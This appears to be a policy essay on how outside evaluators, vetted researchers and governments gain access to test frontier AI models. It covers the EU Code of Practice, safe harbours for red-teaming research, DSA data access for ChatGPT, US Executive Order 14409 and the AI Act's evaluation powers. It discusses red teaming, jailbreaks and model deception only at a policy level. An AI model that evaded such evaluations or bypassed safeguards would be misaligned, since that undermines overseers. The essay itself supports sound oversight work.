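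As part of the risk assessment before release, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators test such a model, as well as its own staff. The Code allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which broadly means that it scores no higher on relevant tests and has no known differences that would raise the risk. It can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

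Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Nonprofits, small firms and universities can all meet these criteria. The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. It makes the first judgment of what is adequate, a term that leaves much room for disagreement.

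After release, the Code requires something closer to an open programme. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The exception for similarly safe models still applies. Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, and may set different criteria and security measures for each kind of access. Anthropic's credit programme alone could not meet this duty, because it excludes unreleased models.

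The publication duty applies only to this post-release access. For tests before release, the Code defines the qualifications an evaluator needs but does not require the company to publish how it chooses among qualified candidates. It also gives rejected applicants no right to reasons or an appeal.

The Code also forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators in the post-release scheme for their tests or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation and an account ban would be technical. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

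- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain.

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The procedure may not let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The time limit helps researchers because a company could otherwise delay unfavourable findings until it had replaced the model. However, the company could abuse the exception, since it is the first to judge whether it applies.

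### Safe harbours for good-faith research

The Code's protection covers evaluators whom a company has admitted. A critic who tests the same model through an ordinary paid account gets nothing from it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted developers to protect research according to how people conduct it, so that a researcher would not need the company's favour first. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

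Under the legal half of the proposal, the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows published rules for disclosing flaws. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that American researchers might want this promise because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law by holding that someone who is entitled to information does not break the Act merely by using that access for an improper purpose. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text through a valid account has arguably broken only the terms of service, but no court had settled the point when the study appeared. The Justice Department has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A developer's promise doesn't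 bind prosecutors or copyright owners.

The technical half protects researchers' accounts from suspension. It is harder to design, because a researcher probing a safeguard and a criminal trying to defeat it may send the same prompts. If the developer exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted independent reviewers, such as trusted universities or nonprofits, to handle researchers' applications, and a fair appeal for people whose accounts the developer had suspended. This brings back some advance screening, but the independent reviewers do it instead of the company under study.

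A public event had already shown that developers could make exceptions to their filters for testers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a mass red-teaming exercise. Harrington and Vermeulen describe how the companies set up access so that offensive prompts would not lead to bans and testers could send many queries. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting flaws. However, a short event with supervised machines is much easier to control than a year of research from people's homes.

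*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who file reports. Developers would protect these researchers and run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of harm, whereas traditional bug bounties concentrate on software security. A coordinating centre would pass reports to everyone affected. This would help when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because the finder may not know which companies to warn.

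Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. By August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly protected good-faith security research, but Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any of the six developers protected people who reported safety problems. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI had extended its promise to academic safety research after seeing a draft of their proposal, though the promise's scope was somewhat ambiguous. On the technical side, OpenAI has its appeal process and Anthropic labels the accounts of exempted collaborators. Company staff make the decisions in both cases, so the published researcher programmes still lack independent review.

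A safe harbour would cost developers little money and would help people whom no company would invite. But it would cover only what outsiders can already see. It would not entitle anyone to a helpful-only model or an internal test report. Developers could not sensibly hand these out on a promise of good behaviour, so someone still has to choose who receives privileged access.

### How much discretion developers should have

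Developers have three good arguments for making that choice. First, they can act fast: Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is slowing Red Team decisions. Second, they know which capabilities are dangerous, often before anybody outside has seen the model. Third, they can cut off a stolen login without waiting for a committee to meet.

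These arguments are strongest for the cybersecurity programmes, where a bad admission could help an attacker within hours. They are weaker for research credits, because OpenAI applicants may wait months anyway and security is barely relevant when the grant buys only public access. Anthropic gives detailed criteria to firms that want to write exploits, but it doesn't tell academics why it refused them $1,000 to study safety. It cites the number of applicants, which is a fair reason not to write individual letters but doesn't explain why it couldn't publish a scoring guide or its acceptance rate.

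A company that understands a model's risks may still not know who would examine them well. Its staff may understand the model's hacking ability better than anyone, for example, yet overlook a linguist who could show that its safeguards fail in Swahili. The staff also have an interest in the result. Examiners who have been easy to work with are more likely to be invited back, and they know this, so even an honest company can end up with lenient examiners.

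It is hard to establish how often developers exclude critics. It is nearly impossible when developers don't explain refusals, because a rejected critic can't tell whether the reason was the criticism, the proposal or a long queue. The closest example is Midjourney's closure of researchers' accounts, since their research could have helped copyright owners sue the company. But the researchers were also producing images that Midjourney's terms prohibited, so the closures do not prove that it was punishing criticism.

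The programmes' rules put poorer institutions at a disadvantage. OpenAI's stated preference for researchers with little money helps, but its stronger programmes require an individual to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which is a modest expense. An organisation that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access needs background checks, company-controlled devices and network controls, which a large bank already has and a small university laboratory may not. Both companies also refuse applicants from countries where they do not offer the service. Most of these conditions have a plausible security purpose, and dropping them would be a mistake. A developer could instead let a poorer team work on the developer's own secured machines, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic.

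Developers need to be able to suspend an account immediately when they suspect misuse, but they have a much weaker claim to make the final decision on whether the suspension was right or whether a refused applicant was qualified. An outside reviewer could see the developer's reasons in confidence, including details of identity checks that would help fraudsters if published, and reverse mistakes without delaying the original decision.

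## How EU regulators vet researchers under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, lets researchers approved by a public authority obtain internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, even when the company would rather keep it. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent regulator that helps vet applicants and can order companies based in its country to supply the data. The services covered are mostly social networks, online shops and search engines, but the list has included ChatGPT since August 2026.

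### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 159.1 million such users in the six months to March 2026. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet these duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data.

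ChatGPT fits awkwardly into the DSA's search engine category. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a conference talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, explained that the DSA has no category for very large AI services. ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, but it also answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the designation does not appear to separate these functions. The Commission has separated a service's functions before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. OpenAI would then have to assess the chat function's risks too, but the point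 is unsettled.

Much research depends on the answer. A study of which news sites ChatGPT cites is clearly about search, but the psychologist studying lonely teenagers' reliance on a chatbot has a weaker case. Although the DSA covers risks to minors and to mental well-being, the conversations most relevant to the study may involve no web search.

Researchers can ask for data in two ways. Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, they can ask the company directly for publicly accessible data. They don't need an institutional affiliation or a promise to publish their results for free, both of which the European Commission (2025) lists among the additional conditions for vetted researchers. This route is more useful for studying a social network, where many posts are public, than for studying ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that isn't public,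 but they must go through a Digital Services Coordinator.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which lays down the vetting procedure, gives examples of what researchers can request under Article 40(4). They include:

- individual users' histories of what they saw and how they responded;
- the data a company uses to personalise recommendations;
- the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different users;
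- records of how content moderation works and when the company changed it.

For ChatGPT, this could mean users' questions, the answers and sources they received, and the dates when OpenAI changed its safeguards. Researchers could then check OpenAI's published usage studies against the conversations they are based on. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is not a designated service, so researchers cannot get access to its users' conversations under the Act.

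### Does "data" include the model?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined how companies tried to define the word when the Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation in late 2024. Amazon and Booking.com argued that it should cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said that companies should not have to create data they did not already hold, for example by building new logging tools.

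The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, that they may request any type of data if they meet the legal conditions. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA's rules on risk offer a chance to look "under the hood" of ChatGPT, because everything from its training data to the ranking of its outputs affects the information people receive.

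On this reading, a researcher could ask for documents about the training data, the rules for ranking sources or the results of OpenAI's own tests. The case for access to a model's internals is weaker. To supply activations, OpenAI would have to run the model and record them, and it could object, as Meta did, that this means creating new data. The weights already exist as a file, but the researcher would have to show that a study of risks to society needs them, and OpenAI could point to the damage that theft of the weights would do. Vetted researchers also get data rather than use of a system, and none of the regulation's examples suggests a right to query an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed.

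### The seven conditions

Article 40(8) of the DSA sets seven conditions, and each named member of a team must meet them.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or proof of another legal tie |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration covering interests relevant to the project |
| Disclosed funding | Each funder's name, the amount, type and duration of support, and whether the funder has confirmed it |
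| Data security and confidentiality | The risks, the safeguards against them and, for example, a letter from the university committing its facilities; for personal data, also a legal basis and a risk assessment |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for the choice of data, format and period; if the data is available elsewhere, reasons why that source will not do |
| Systemic-risk purpose | A description of research that helps to explain a risk to the EU or to judge the company's measures against it |
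| Free publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time |

"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in the DSA than in the EU's AI Act. In the DSA, it covers harms to society that a service may cause or worsen, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, elections, public security or public health. A study of whether ChatGPT could help someone build a weapon might qualify as research on public security, but the researcher would have to tie the danger to the designated service.

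Coimisiún na Meán says that an applicant with a commercial interest is ineligible even if they declare it. Disclosure works best when readers can check the research, but vetted researchers may not show the data to anyone outside the approved team, even their paper's peer reviewers. Readers therefore have to rely much more on the researchers' independence.

The affiliation requirement excludes more people than any other condition. The law takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright rules. The definition covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main aim is scientific research, if they are non-profit or have an officially recognised public-interest mission. Coimisiún na Meán adds that civil society organisations may count if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of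 automated systems, applied on this basis in the first week of the scheme. It asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary. AlgorithmWatch expected to deal with German regulators, although they would not have the final say.

Neither a journalist employed by a newspaper nor an independent researcher qualifies. The regulation accepts legal ties other than employment, so a formal university fellowship might help, but the journalist would still have to show that the newspaper's commercial interests did not affect the project. Without an affiliation, both are limited to public data. A commercial audit firm usually won't qualify either, even if its staff are competent.

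Researchers outside the EU can apply if they study a risk within it. They don't have a home coordinator to help them, and any personal data that leaves the EU needs additional legal protection. *Data Access for Researchers*, by the Argentine free-expression research centre CELE, points out that these applicants must provide the same analysis of risks and safeguards as everyone else. This is harder for a university whose lawyers have never worked with EU data protection law.

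### From the portal to the reasoned request

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to assess whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for more. They then have to find out what else the company holds. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but according to Bruns, Weller called the catalogues highly superficial so far. Researchers may ask for data that is not in the catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists.

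The team then applies through the Commission's online portal, which opened in late October 2025, and submits a separate application for each platform. Researchers in the EU can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform company is established. The coordinator in the company's country makes the decision in either case. That is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025. It will probably handle ChatGPT as well, because OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names an Irish subsidiary as the company that reports ChatGPT's search users.

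The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, either to send the company a reasoned request, which is a formal order to provide the data, or to tell the lead researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. It may consult data protection authorities, as well as outside experts who have no ties to the company or the applicants. A deadline and a reasoned refusal are more than Anthropic offers applicants for its research credits.

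A reasoned request states when access begins and ends and how the researchers will receive the data. The coordinator chooses the method. The company can suggest one in its catalogue, but the European Commission's regulation leaves the coordinator free to choose another. Harmless statistics might go straight to the university's servers. For sensitive data, the coordinator can insist on a secure processing environment, a controlled system in which researchers analyse the data but cannot take it away. Whoever runs the environment must provide documents showing that it:

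- limits the risk that anyone will read, copy, change or remove data without permission;
- gives each researcher a personal login that opens only the data in the request;
- keeps logs that identify who did what, for long enough to audit the work;
- provides enough computing power for the project;
- checks that these measures are effective.

The computing requirement matters because a company could otherwise technically comply while giving researchers a machine too slow to finish the analysis. The logs are more of a problem because the regulation allows the company under study to run the environment itself, and it might use them to follow the research and prepare its reply before publication. A coordinator worried about this can choose an environment run by a third party.

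The company must also supply the codebooks and other documents that researchers need to understand the data. Unless the reasoned request allows it, the company may not hinder the research by adding its own rules on storage or deletion or by banning standard analytical software. These requirements remove much of the bargaining power that a developer has when it writes the access contract itself. The company can still ask the coordinator to amend the request, but only within 15 days.

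The coordinator publishes a summary of each request on the portal, including the topic, the data and the method of access, so later applicants can see what succeeded. Vetted status covers only one project and the people named in it. Researchers must apply again to add a colleague, get more time or use the same data to answer a different question. The status is therefore closer to a permit than to a professional qualification, and a researcher who has it for TikTok would still need to apply again for ChatGPT.

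### Demand and results

Before the scheme opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, expected many applications. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) gathered 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of these researchers, 103 planned to apply within a year. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. The largest group, 42%, wanted to study civic discourse, elections and public security.

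The survey also suggests how well access works when companies handle applications themselves, as they do for public data under Article 40(12). Of 27 respondents who had applied to a platform's existing access programme, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. That is a poor record for letting companies decide who gets data, although 27 people are too few to give a reliable rate.

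By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. The total was about a ninth of what the survey's respondents alone had planned for the first six months. The regulator had warned that its figures were only indicative, because it found respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on. People who answer a survey about data access are likely to be unusually keen on it, and saying they plan to apply doesn't commit them to doing so.

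The survey suggests some reasons for the gap. Only 16% of respondents had full funding for their planned applications, and 58% named funding as a barrier. Just 39% had access to a secure processing environment, and 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from research on platforms. The regulators' guidance also came late. The Irish guidance for applicants appeared in February 2026 (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026), almost four months after the portal opened.

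No one had obtained any data by May. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), a Commission official said that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, said that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to order a company to provide data. At the most recent count, which Bruns recorded from Weller's talk on 16 September 2026, coordinators had still approved none of the applications.

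Almost eleven months without an approval is a bad result for a scheme with an 80-day limit, even allowing for late applications and justified extensions, but it does not show that the conditions are impossible to meet. Weller also said that coordinators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approving an application, so some of the delay may come from helping applicants improve weak applications. The companies bear little of the blame at this stage, because they have nothing to comply with until a coordinator issues a request. If they then refuse, the Commission is responsible for enforcement, and it has already fined X in a case about researchers' access to public data.

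### An application that failed five conditions

*If at first you don't succeed* is the best account of a refusal, written by Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose team was refused. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that were public but hard to collect, and for internal material such as reported content and the guidelines TikTok's moderators used.

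These were not naive applicants. Two of them had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, and they prepared their data security plans to the standard that had won them research grants. They applied through the Dutch coordinator. On 19 February 2026, around the end of the 80 working days, the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven conditions:

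- they had not proved their affiliation;
- they had said too little about their independence from commercial interests;
- they had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
- they had not justified the data and the time frames they requested;
- they had not explained clearly enough what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

That leaves the disclosure of funding and the link to a systemic risk. The Commission had made that link easier to show by opening its own investigation into TikTok and election risks. The failure on affiliation is the most surprising, because the researchers worked full time at their universities. They had sent documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only languages in which the Irish regulator assesses applications. The Dutch coordinator's opinion did not bind the Irish regulator.

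Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own approach. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, in which academics persuade other academics that a project is worthwhile. They now see it as a legal procedure, because someone could challenge the regulator's decision in court, so the regulator needs proof of each point. They advise researchers to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Teams from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks. They think an incomplete application also harms others, because it adds to a queue that a few officials in one country have to clear.

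They also accept the heavy burden of proof. The data could expose weaknesses in Europe's elections, and they write that as citizens they would be disappointed if regulators released it without strict safeguards. Their view deserves some weight because they lost under the rules they are defending. But their argument supports strictness about security better than strictness about the language of a contract. A weak security plan is a good reason to withhold sensitive data, whereas a contract's language has no bearing on whether the applicant can be trusted, and asking for a translation would have solved the problem.

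The burden is also lighter for large institutions. A university with its own legal department can assemble the team that Goanta and Iamnitchi recommend, but a small civil society group may have to pay for each specialist before it knows whether it will get any data. In the Irish survey, 74% of respondents had access to legal or contractual services and 79% to a data protection officer. Most of them worked at universities.

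### A worked example: election questions

Suppose three researchers at a Portuguese university want to know how often ChatGPT gave voters wrong information before a national election. They ask for a sample of election questions that Portuguese users put to ChatGPT in the six weeks before the vote, with the answers, the sources it cited and the dates. They also ask for a record of any changes OpenAI made to its election safeguards during that time.

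The team should be able to meet four of the conditions fairly easily. To show affiliation, they can attach employment contracts, the university's statutes and staff profiles, all in English, as *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, a fictional application written for teaching, does. For funding, they need to list their grants. Harm to elections is one of the risks named in the DSA, so their purpose is sound as long as they connect that harm to ChatGPT's search function. They must also commit in writing to publishing their results for free and, given the Dutch case, should say exactly what they will publish. They might promise error rates and paraphrased examples, and rule out quoting any user.

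Commercial independence would normally be easy to show too. The researchers in the teaching example declare that in the past three years they have not worked or consulted for the company or a competitor, or held shares in either. However, one member of our Portuguese team received $1,000 in credits from OpenAI's research programme, and it is unclear from the published conditions whether such a grant counts as a commercial interest. The safest course is to disclose the grant, explain that it paid for a different project and gave OpenAI no control over the findings, and use none of the remaining credits on this project.

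Necessity is harder to show, because anybody can ask ChatGPT about an election. The coordinator will want to know why the team can't write 500 questions and record the answers. The team can reasonably reply that its own questions would not show what voters asked or how many of them received a wrong answer, and that a test today cannot reproduce the answers an earlier version of the model gave in the week before the vote.

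The team must then justify how much data it requests. A random sample of about 9,600 exchanges is enough to estimate the share of wrong answers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however large the total. (The formula, 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², assumes the least favourable case, where half the answers are wrong.) A request for 10,000 exchanges is therefore much easier to defend than a request for all of them. The team should also supply the search terms that identify an election question, so that OpenAI can't object that it would have to invent a new way of classifying its data.

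Security is the hardest condition to meet. People reveal their political opinions when they ask how to vote, and EU data protection law gives such information special protection. They may also mention their health, their employer or a neighbour's name. Even if OpenAI replaced account names with codes, the text could still identify people, and the law would still treat it as personal data. The team needs a legal basis for using it, a data protection impact assessment, and probably a secure processing environment. The team could not send the conversations to an outside AI service to sort them, so it would have to run its own software inside the environment and ask for enough computing power.

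Another difficulty is that the designation may not cover all the data the researchers want. They would like to compare ChatGPT answers that drew on a web search with answers that did not, which would show whether searching makes ChatGPT more accurate. Answers that used a search fall within the designated search engine, but access to the others depends on the untested argument that the chat function is a related system. If the researchers request both in one application, a dispute over the answers without a search could delay access to the rest, so they may do better to file two.

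The researchers could also start with a smaller request. OpenAI could report the number of election questions each week, the share that led to a web search and the websites ChatGPT cited most often. If OpenAI left out very small groups, these figures would identify nobody and could go straight to the university. They would not show whether the answers were right, but the researchers could ask ChatGPT the most common types of question and check the replies. This would be a weaker study of what voters saw, but it would have a much better chance of approval.

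Neither version would be quick. If the team applied in mid-January 2027, soon after OpenAI's duties begin, the coordinator could take until May without missing its deadline. In that case, the researchers could study a spring election only after people had voted, when it was too late to correct the answers.

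## Examiners chosen or cleared by governments

The regulators who vet researchers under the Digital Services Act do not examine ChatGPT themselves. Some governments do run their own tests on the most capable models, and the US government has also begun to influence who else may use a model before the public can. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models, explains that working out how a model could lead to serious harm often takes very sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Governments have a clear advantage over private testers because they hold that information and can use it in their tests. They also have reasons to keep the tests secret, which makes the tests hard for anyone else to judge.

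### Executive Order 14409

The US government first gained access to frontier models through agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early ones, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, handled the work. On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the security agencies a leading role.

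The order applies to a model only if its hacking ability passes a threshold. Agencies measure that ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, but can't tell from any public document. Because the tests concern cyberattacks, a model that was very good at helping people make a pathogen but mediocre at hacking might escape review.

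The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first release to anyone else, which may come well before the public release. The order does not specify whether outside evaluators count as trusted partners. If they do, they might have to wait until the government has finished, and would then have less time for their own tests.

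Thirty days is not long for a thorough examination either. The AI Security Institute has described three tiers of testing. The first is a round of automated tests, which takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, a standard round with more manual work takes another week or two. The most intensive round takes several weeks. A government that worked through the tiers in order could spend four weeks on the first two. The institute gave these figures soon after it was founded, and AI has probably shortened some of the work since, but studies of whether a model helps novices still require human participants.

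The order also requires "appropriate" safeguards for the information officials see, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it leaves the details to the agencies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government tester must work on an isolated machine or may take a job at a rival laboratory the following month, although companies have pressed for limits of this kind on private evaluators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

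Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer could decline to participate, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that the review could be too short to find the danger.

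### What is known about trusted partners

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access under the order is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria that an applicant could try to meet. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the designation of partners as an internal process of government agencies.

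*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, August 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and noted that the government had published no eligibility criteria. A small security firm can look up what Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, but it cannot find out what would get it onto the government's list. De Mooy calls the list "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lack the standing to negotiate a place on it.

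*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how, under secret rules, an administration could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but nobody could rule it out because the names are not public.

The partners are also mostly users of the model. A bank or a water company with early access looks for holes in its own software and has little reason to find out whether the model deceives its developer. The Royal United Services Institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes three groups that the security debate often treats as one: governments, independent evaluators, and defenders who use models to repair their systems. Executive Order 14409 provides for governments and defenders. Independent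 evaluators might benefit from a clause that lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the clause gives them no right to test the model.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without anyone's agreement. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and its Mythos 5 was available to a restricted group. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Officials feared that someone could bypass the models' safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The company could not reliably separate its users by nationality,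 so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. The model with looser safeguards therefore came back first, but only for selected organisations, while the model with stricter safeguards stayed off. That makes sense if the officials trusted the users more than they trusted the safeguards.

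The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

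OpenAI's next launch suggests that other developers noticed what had happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman introduced this as "bad news". The broad launch followed in July, after the administration agreed to it. The Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary in name only, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. Neither can prove that OpenAI acted out of fear of being treated like Anthropic, since it might have gone along anyway to keep good relations with the government, a large customer. Still, a company that refused such a request would now have to consider the risk of a shutdown like Anthropic's.

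The episode is weaker evidence that the government was wrong about Fable 5. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The dispute depended on a technical question, how serious one flaw was, but no independent examiner published an answer.

### The EU's power to evaluate a model

The EU's AI Act, unlike the US order, includes a power to examine models. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to evaluate them since August 2026. It may do so to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the documents requested under Article 91 are not enough to establish this. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.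 In both cases it must first consult the board of member states' representatives.

The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act does not require a particular nationality or a security clearance. A strict reading of independence could still exclude capable people who have worked for a provider or been paid by one.

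The Commission, rather than the experts, requests access, through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably covers a version without safeguards or a study of the model's internals, though a provider could dispute what is appropriate. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the model's internal testing and safeguards.

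Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules that set out the procedure for selecting experts and the detailed conditions of an evaluation. Without these rules, a university laboratory knows what qualities the Commission wants in experts but not how it will choose them.

The Royal United Services Institute treats the contrast with Washington as the central issue. Both governments want to look inside models, but the EU does so under a published statute, while the US order depends on a threshold that outsiders can't see. A drawback of the European approach is that laboratories, as the same article notes, are reluctant to open up to the AI Office because it is a regulator. If an engineer volunteers an embarrassing test result, the regulator may use it as evidence for a fine. Article 92 also permits investigation only when there is a reason, so it does not guarantee that anyone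 will examine each new model before release.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models before release by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to compel them. In an early account, the institute called itself a "constructive partner" that helps companies improve their safeguards, and said the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe. It chose its own priorities, starting with chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards. Its remit is much wider than that of the American classified benchmark.

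Cooperation has led developers to fix problems before release, but an agreement lasts only while both sides want it. Semafor reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, and the institute had no power to order it to do so or to fine it. Read literally, the American export order's ban on foreign nationals also covered the British testers, so an allied government's examiners could have lost access to a model partway through testing it.

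### Amodei's proposal and the reply

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company had been the target of the export order, proposed that Congress write government scrutiny into law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law for frontier laboratories with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

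David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, usually by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. The worry is reasonable, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year, but 10% of the budget of a start-up with $10 million to spend.

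A law confined to frontier laboratories would at first spare that start-up and bind Anthropic before almost anyone else. If the start-up later came close to the frontier, it could face costs that Anthropic had not faced at the same stage. Capture could also happen through staffing. If only people trained at the big laboratories qualify as embedded evaluators, the laboratories will in effect supply their own examiners.

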